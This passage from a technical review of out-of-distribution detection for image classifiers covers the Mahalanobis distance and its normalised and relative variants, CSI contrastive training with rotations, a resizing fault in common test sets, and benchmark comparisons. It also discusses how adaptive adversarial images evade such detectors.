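Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a more realistic case, in which the OOD images available for tuning differ in kind from those in the test. They tuned the detector for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on house numbers and tested it on LSUN scenes. Its AUROC was 43.4%, worse than chance, compared with 98.2% when they tuned it on LSUN. When they tuned it on TinyImageNet photographs and tested it on house numbers, the AUROC was 90.9%. House numbers seem too narrow a sample of unfamiliar images for tuning, as they were for training in the 2017 paper.

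### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi also asked why the detector works, since its assumption that all classes share the same covariance is implausible. A softmax layer compares directions more than positions, so the features of different classes tend to spread outwards from the origin like spokes, each with a different covariance.

They split the distance into principal components, which are directions in feature space ordered by how much the training features vary along them. If $y_i$ is the displacement of an image from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction, then the squared Mahalanobis distance is

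$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

This calculation extends the two-feature example to more features. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives the most weight to displacements in directions where familiar images hardly vary.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then simplified the detector by using a single mean and covariance for all the training images, regardless of class. On the CIFAR-10 and house-number test, the AUROC was the same as with the original detector, at 93.9% for the plain score and 99.1% with both refinements. So the detector hardly needed the class information that its justification relies on.

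The next experiment separated the nine directions with the most variance from the other 503. A simple classifier that used only the first nine was 94.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as with all 512, while one that used the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. But those 503 directions were enough for detection, with an AUROC of 93.9%. In this test, the detector relied mainly on information that the network had kept but barely used for classification. This differs greatly from the original explanation, but it doesn't answer the objection that having unusual features is not the same as coming from a different source.

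If the distance and the softmax use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score as another input to the logistic regression. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet tuned on house numbers, this raised the AUROC on LSUN from 68.8% to 84.6%. For the ResNet, the increase was only from 43.4% to 51.9%, while the version without classes reached 76.7% on its own. The combination is useful but doesn't solve the tuning problem.

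### Repairs to the distance

Later researchers mostly used only the penultimate layer, which removes the need to find layer weights. The main fixes since then have been to the distance itself.

Ren and colleagues (2021) proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images that are close to the training data. The method fits an additional Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to this Gaussian from the usual distance to the nearest class. The two distances nearly cancel in directions where the classes don't differ, so the score depends mostly on directions that distinguish classes.

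The subtraction removes the directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful for detecting house numbers, but the two findings need not conflict because they concern different outliers. A house number can differ from an animal photograph in many ways that are irrelevant to the classes, while a new kind of animal may differ mainly in the ways that distinguish one animal from another.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the distances on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to know why the Mahalanobis detector works very well on some networks and badly on others. One network, a SwinV2, classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its detector accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, a test set that its makers cleaned of ImageNet objects. A vision transformer with a lower accuracy of 84.5% accepted only 31.3%. (These are false positive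 rates at 95% TPR.)

They traced the difference to the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. In many dimensions, nearly all vectors from a Gaussian distribution have about the same length. For example, if 1,024 independent Gaussian features have mean 0 and variance 1, the length is almost always between 30 and 34. The vision transformer's features behaved roughly like this. The SwinV2's feature lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them.

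The variation matters because images with short feature vectors tended to get small distances, whether or not they were familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the feature vectors of unfamiliar images. Lengthening them improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. This also explains some failures on very simple images, such as a plain black picture, which produces little activity in the network. Its feature vector is therefore short, and the detector accepts it.

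Their repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

For example, $(3,4)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ point in the same direction but have lengths of 5 and 1. After this step, both are $(0.6,0.8)$. The table shows false positive rates averaged over the 44 networks and five unfamiliar datasets.

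| Detector | Original features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax confidence) | 52.7% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 networks. For the SwinV2 on NINCO, it reduced the false positive rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. The SwinV2's detector had also failed 10 of 17 tests with noise and other simple images, but passed all of them after normalising. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose features were already close to Gaussian, so normalising had little to correct.

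This repair is the most convincing because it has a tested explanation, works on many networks and needs no tuning. Subtracting the global distance made little difference on average, although it lowered the false positive rate by about 5 points on NINCO. The best average false positive rate is still 34.9%, so the repaired detector accepts about a third of the unfamiliar images.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) returned to using several layers. Its system computes the Mahalanobis distance from normalised features in a middle and a late layer of a small ResNet, then feeds it into another small network along with two other measures of uncertainty. Trained on CIFAR-10, the system had an average AUROC of 94.8% over three kinds of unfamiliar images, compared with 67.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

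Most of that gap probably doesn't come from the extra layer. Ray's version with only the late layer averaged 92.7%, so the middle layer added one or two points. The comparison also used a weaker classifier for the plain distance, with 87.1% accuracy instead of 93.1%. On house numbers, the plain distance had an AUROC of 60.7% in Ray's experiments and 93.9% in the similar test by Lee and colleagues, which again shows how much the result depends on the network. Ray trained the last part of the system on 5,000 house numbers and then used other house numbers as one of the three tests. A version trained with only noise as outliers still averaged 93.8%, but noise was also one of the tests.

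### Adversarial examples

Lee and colleagues also proposed using the detector to find adversarial examples, reasoning that an altered image might fool the softmax but still have unusual features. They tested it on four attacks. Their most prominent result is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 93.7% to zero with small changes to the images. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 95.8% on these images, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector, which uses distances to an image's nearest neighbours.

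The paper's introduction describes this result as a rise in TNR from 82.9% to 95.8%, but the results table gives it as AUROC. A TNR of 95.8% would be a much stronger result.

In these tests, Lee and colleagues trained the detector's layer weights on examples of the same attack it had to detect. When they trained it on only the simplest of the four attacks, its AUROC was still 93.9% on the Carlini–Wagner attack but dropped from 91.6% to 78.1% on the DeepFool attack.

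Other groups got mixed results. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, measured an AUROC of 96.5% on the Carlini–Wagner attack for CIFAR-10, close to the original figure. But for CIFAR-100 they measured 74.4%, compared with the 91.8% Lee and colleagues had reported. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, got 94.1% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, but only 65.0% for one on ImageNet and 62.2% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Both groups were proposing rival detectors, and the details of the attacks may have differed. The good results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 seem solid, but they don't carry over reliably to other networks and datasets.

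In all of these results, the attacker ignores the detector. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. Lee and colleagues included one in an appendix, using "garbage" images that look like random noise but which the classifier assigns to a chosen class. They found that the Mahalanobis detector distinguished these from real CIFAR-10 images better than the other detectors did, and concluded that the method is robust to such attacks.

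That conclusion goes too far. An attacker would usually want a normal-looking picture that the classifier gets wrong, not a garbage image. When Mao and colleagues tested adversarial examples made with knowledge of the detector, up to 80% of them got past it.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji reported an even clearer failure with a different kind of image. Borji altered CIFAR-10 pictures so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, yet the classifier still gave the correct label with nearly 100% confidence. In a small trial, five people recognised only about 8% of the most heavily altered pictures. A detector should flag these pictures because they no longer look like the training data, even though they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the classifier still labels them correctly.

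When the attacker ignored the detector, the Mahalanobis distance caught 100% of the altered images, while softmax confidence caught none. Under an adaptive attack designed to evade the detector, the Mahalanobis distance caught 0%, and the classifier still gave at least 99% of the images their original label. The adaptive attack did not need larger alterations to avoid detection.

Lee and colleagues had offered some reassurance that an attacker would need the detector's means and covariance, which require information about the training data. Borji's results undermine this, because the same images also got past a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji had fitted on separate data and not used in the attack.

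## Learning to spot novelty from altered training images

The Mahalanobis detector uses the features an ordinary classifier learns, which may not capture what makes an image unfamiliar. CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") instead trains a network to produce features suited to detection. It needs no outlier images, and its main version needs no class labels.

### Contrastive learning

CSI builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same image. The method makes two altered versions of each training image, called views, by randomly cropping, mirroring, recolouring or greying it. Training makes the features of the two views more similar to each other and less similar to those of every other image in the batch.

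Tack and colleagues started from SimCLR, a version of contrastive learning that Chen and colleagues published in 2020. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the feature vectors of two views of the same image, the loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. The formula is the cross-entropy for picking the right match from a set of candidates, so the loss falls as the match becomes more similar relative to the other candidates.

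The choice of alterations strongly affects detection. Cropping makes the network match different parts of the same object, and when Tack and colleagues left it out, the average AUROC in their main test fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, close to chance.

### Counting rotated copies as different images

Chen and colleagues had found that some alterations, including rotation, can make SimCLR's features worse for classification. Tack and colleagues used these alterations in CSI, which rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the results as four different images rather than as versions of the same one. Training therefore pushes the features of an upside-down horse away from those of the upright one.

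Suppose a batch has 32 images. Four rotations make 128 pictures, and two views of each make 256 items. Each item has one match and 254 items to be pushed away from: 6 views of the same image in other orientations and 248 views of other images. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is $\ln 255 \approx 5.54$. If the match has a similarity of 1 and all the others have 0, it falls to 3.57. (The real batches were four times as large.)

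CSI also trains a small classifier on top of the features to predict how far each image has been rotated. The two losses have equal weight.

The method uses rotated copies as stand-ins for outliers close to the training data. The 2017 confidence loss also used such outliers but needed a generator to make them, while rotating an image takes almost no computation. Tack and colleagues tried adding real outlier images as well, but this made detection worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also trains the network to tell the outliers apart from each other.

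Their main test was one-class detection. They trained a network on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as horses, used the other nine classes as unfamiliar images, and averaged the AUROC over all ten choices of class. Plain SimCLR scored 87.9%. The table shows the results of adding one more alteration, either to make matching views or to make images that are treated as different. The second column gives plain SimCLR's AUROC for detecting the altered copies.

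| Added alteration | Detectability | Copies count as matches | Copies count as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Missing patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Rotation seriously hurt detection when rotated copies were treated as matches, and helped the most when they were treated as different. The 94.3% result also includes the benefit of predicting the rotation. Pushing rotated copies apart without predicting the rotation gave 91.6%, and predicting it without contrastive learning gave 88.6%.

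### From features to a score

CSI's basic score multiplies an image's similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$ by the length of its own feature vector:

$$s(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

The length helps, which is surprising because the training loss depends only on directions. But Tack and colleagues found that the vectors of familiar images became longer than those of unfamiliar ones during training. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to increase the cosine. If the features of two views are a distance of 1 apart, their cosine is 0.5 when both vectors have length 1 and 0.995 when both have length 10.

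With scores combined over the four rotations, the length of the feature vector alone gave an AUROC of 92.7% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for the similarity alone and 93.3% for their product. Length may work this well only in networks trained this way. Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter feature vectors, and their fix for the Mahalanobis distance discards the length.

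To combine the scores, CSI turns the test image to each of the four orientations and compares each copy with training images turned the same way. It then adds the rotation classifier's logit for the correct rotation:

$$s_{\mathrm{CSI}}(x) = \sum_{S} \left[ \lambda_S \, s(S(x)) + \lambda'_S \, r_S(S(x)) \right]$$

$S$ stands for a rotation, $r_S$ is the logit for that rotation, and the weights $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda'_S$, set using the training images, put the terms on the same scale. The logit is useful because a network trained only on horses may fail to predict how a ship has been rotated.

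The final score is an average over random views of the test image, which makes detection slow. Using 40 views instead of 4 raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%, and leaving out unusually extreme crops added another 0.2 points. Memory is less of a problem, since replacing the stored training features with 1% as many cluster centres lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

### Results with and without labels

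On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI had an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method, which predicts rotations and shifts of the image. CSI's lead was larger on 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, where it scored 89.6% against 79.8%. But some pairs of classes were harder to tell apart than average. A network trained on cats detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0%, although one trained on dogs detected cats with 90.3%.

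If labels are available, CSI can use a version of supervised contrastive learning in which images match only if they share both class and rotation, so CIFAR-10 has 40 groups instead of 10. Tack and colleagues then trained an ordinary softmax classifier on the features and used its confidence as the detection score. Another version classifies all four rotations of an image and averages the logits, which takes four times as long.

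| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 6.44% | 85.8% | 88.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.8% | 5.56% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| CSI | 94.8% | 4.40% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CSI, averaged over rotations | 96.1% | 3.50% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

CSI improved accuracy, calibration and detection together, which is unusual. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.44% to 4.40%, though supervised contrastive learning without rotations accounts for a little under half of that drop. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which lowered ECE far more than the group's own training method did in the 2017 paper. Tack and colleagues say temperature scaling can be combined with CSI, but their results don't show how much of CSI's advantage would remain.

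### When rotation is the wrong choice

Rotation only works if the training images have a right way up. Many textures look the same from every side, so CSI would have to push apart copies that hardly differ. Tack and colleagues trained on texture photographs, with pictures of textiles as the unfamiliar images. Rotation made detection worse than plain SimCLR, while noise made it better. Aerial photographs and pictures of steel surfaces could cause the same problem. (Textures are easy to detect when they are the unfamiliar images: a network trained on photographs of 30 kinds of object had an AUROC of 96.9% on them.)

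The designer therefore has to guess what kind of change matters. The detectability test in the table of alterations can help, and it needs no outliers. Rotation and shuffled pieces scored highest on it and were also the two best choices for CIFAR-10. But the missing patch came third for detectability and helped less than blur or noise. More fundamentally, the test measures how much an alteration changes the training images, and outliers met in use may differ from those images in some other way.

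### The faulty test images

While testing CSI, Tack and colleagues found that incorrect resizing had left artificial noise in two of the field's most popular test sets, the resized LSUN and ImageNet images that Liang and colleagues had released with ODIN. A detector could therefore recognise these images without learning anything about their content.

Tack and colleagues demonstrated this with a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for CIFAR-10 training images. The score's AUROC was 95.7% on the resized LSUN images and 90.5% on the resized ImageNet images. On new versions they made with a correct resizing procedure, it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

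The neural detectors also did worse on the corrected images. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels.

| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

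The LSUN comparison is cleaner because the corrected ImageNet set also uses different classes. On LSUN, CSI's lead over rotation prediction grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points with the corrected images, so the faulty ones had made the gap between the methods look smaller than it was.

The fault also affects the group's earlier work. The supplement to the 2018 Mahalanobis paper links to the ODIN release for the LSUN and TinyImageNet images, which appear in 12 of the paper's 18 tests. The other six, including the one with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, don't use these files. ODIN's results on resized images have the same problem, and the LSUN and TinyImageNet results in the 2017 paper probably do too.

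The noise may also explain why early layers did so well in the Mahalanobis paper, because those layers respond to fine detail, where a resizing fault would show up. Nobody has reported rerunning the original detector on corrected files, but its results on a later benchmark are consistent with this explanation.

### CSI and the Mahalanobis detector on the same benchmark

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under the same rules. They left out the faulty files, citing CSI, and tuned the detectors on outliers from classes that did not appear in the test. They also separated "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

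The table shows AUROCs averaged over three training runs. CSI's near-OOD score for CIFAR-100 comes from *RankOOD* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark's results alongside those of its own method.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
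| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 66.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% |
| CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% | 71.5% | 66.3% |

CSI beat the one-layer Mahalanobis detector in every comparison except on far images for CIFAR-100. But it beat the baseline by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and did much worse than it on CIFAR-100. Relative Mahalanobis, which needs no special training, did slightly better than CSI on CIFAR-10 and far better on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector that uses several layers, the strongest version in 2018, was worse than chance on near images for CIFAR-100.

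CSI may have done badly partly because its networks trained badly. They were only 61.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 they reached 91.2%, below the 94.8% that Tack and colleagues had reported for their own labelled version. The benchmark probably understates what CSI can do, but it suggests that CSI is hard to get working on a new dataset. A simpler method that predicts rotations scored 92.7% on near images for CIFAR-10 and 76.4% for CIFAR-100, ahead of CSI on both, although CSI had easily beaten it in tests without labels.

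CSI is also difficult to run on large datasets. Zhang and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet with their computing resources. The best results on the full ImageNet benchmark came from detectors applied to already trained networks.

OpenOOD's near and far groups were still in use in 2026, when Genç et al. used them to compare four ways of training classifiers in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. Near test sets are more likely than far ones to contain familiar classes by mistake, so they need careful checking. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) discusses this risk.

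The newest large comparison, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), covers 23 detectors that need no retraining, so it leaves out CSI. Krumpl and colleagues tested them on everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. The several-layer Mahalanobis detector had the best average AUROC on the medical images, 98.4%, but only 54.4% on ImageNet. Its layer weights depended heavily on the outliers used for tuning. The one-layer version with normalised features was steadier, averaging 87.2% on everyday photographs, 84.1% on medical images and 96.1% on industrial ones.

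### Have large pretrained models replaced CSI?

CSI requires training a network specially for each new dataset. For everyday photographs, most people instead use detectors that work on a finished network. Müller and Hein attribute this to the fact that the best image models now learn from huge collections that outside researchers often can't obtain, and retraining such models is rarely practical.

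In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested an alternative that needs neither labels nor further training of the model. They applied the Mahalanobis distance without classes to features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, large image models trained without labels. With DINOv2 features and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 95.2%, compared with 89.2% for CSI without labels.

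On house numbers the order was reversed, with Barkley and colleagues getting 82.9% and CSI 99.8%. These figures come from separate papers with different networks and image sizes, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a large pretrained model helps most with images close to the training data, which are hardest for other methods, but can still miss images that look clearly different to a person.

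Newer methods for the one-class test that CSI was designed for also use pretrained models. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) describes GeneralAD, which uses the pretrained model DINOv2, as the leading general method for detection with a single familiar class.

Contrastive learning has remained more useful than CSI. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that anomaly detection worked best with models trained using both contrastive learning and filling in hidden parts of images, a group in which it includes DINOv2. Across the pretrained models in that study, anomaly detection performance also had a strong positive correlation with the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier using their features ($R^2 = 0.91$).

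Tack and colleagues, however, had found that CSI's training was much better than SimCLR's for detection even though its features were no better for classification. When the networks were trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10, a simple classifier was 90.5% accurate with SimCLR's features and 90.2% with CSI's. Better general-purpose features may therefore be enough for most photographs. Special training like CSI's could still help with data unlike anything in the large collections, but the designer would again have to work out which alterations to use.
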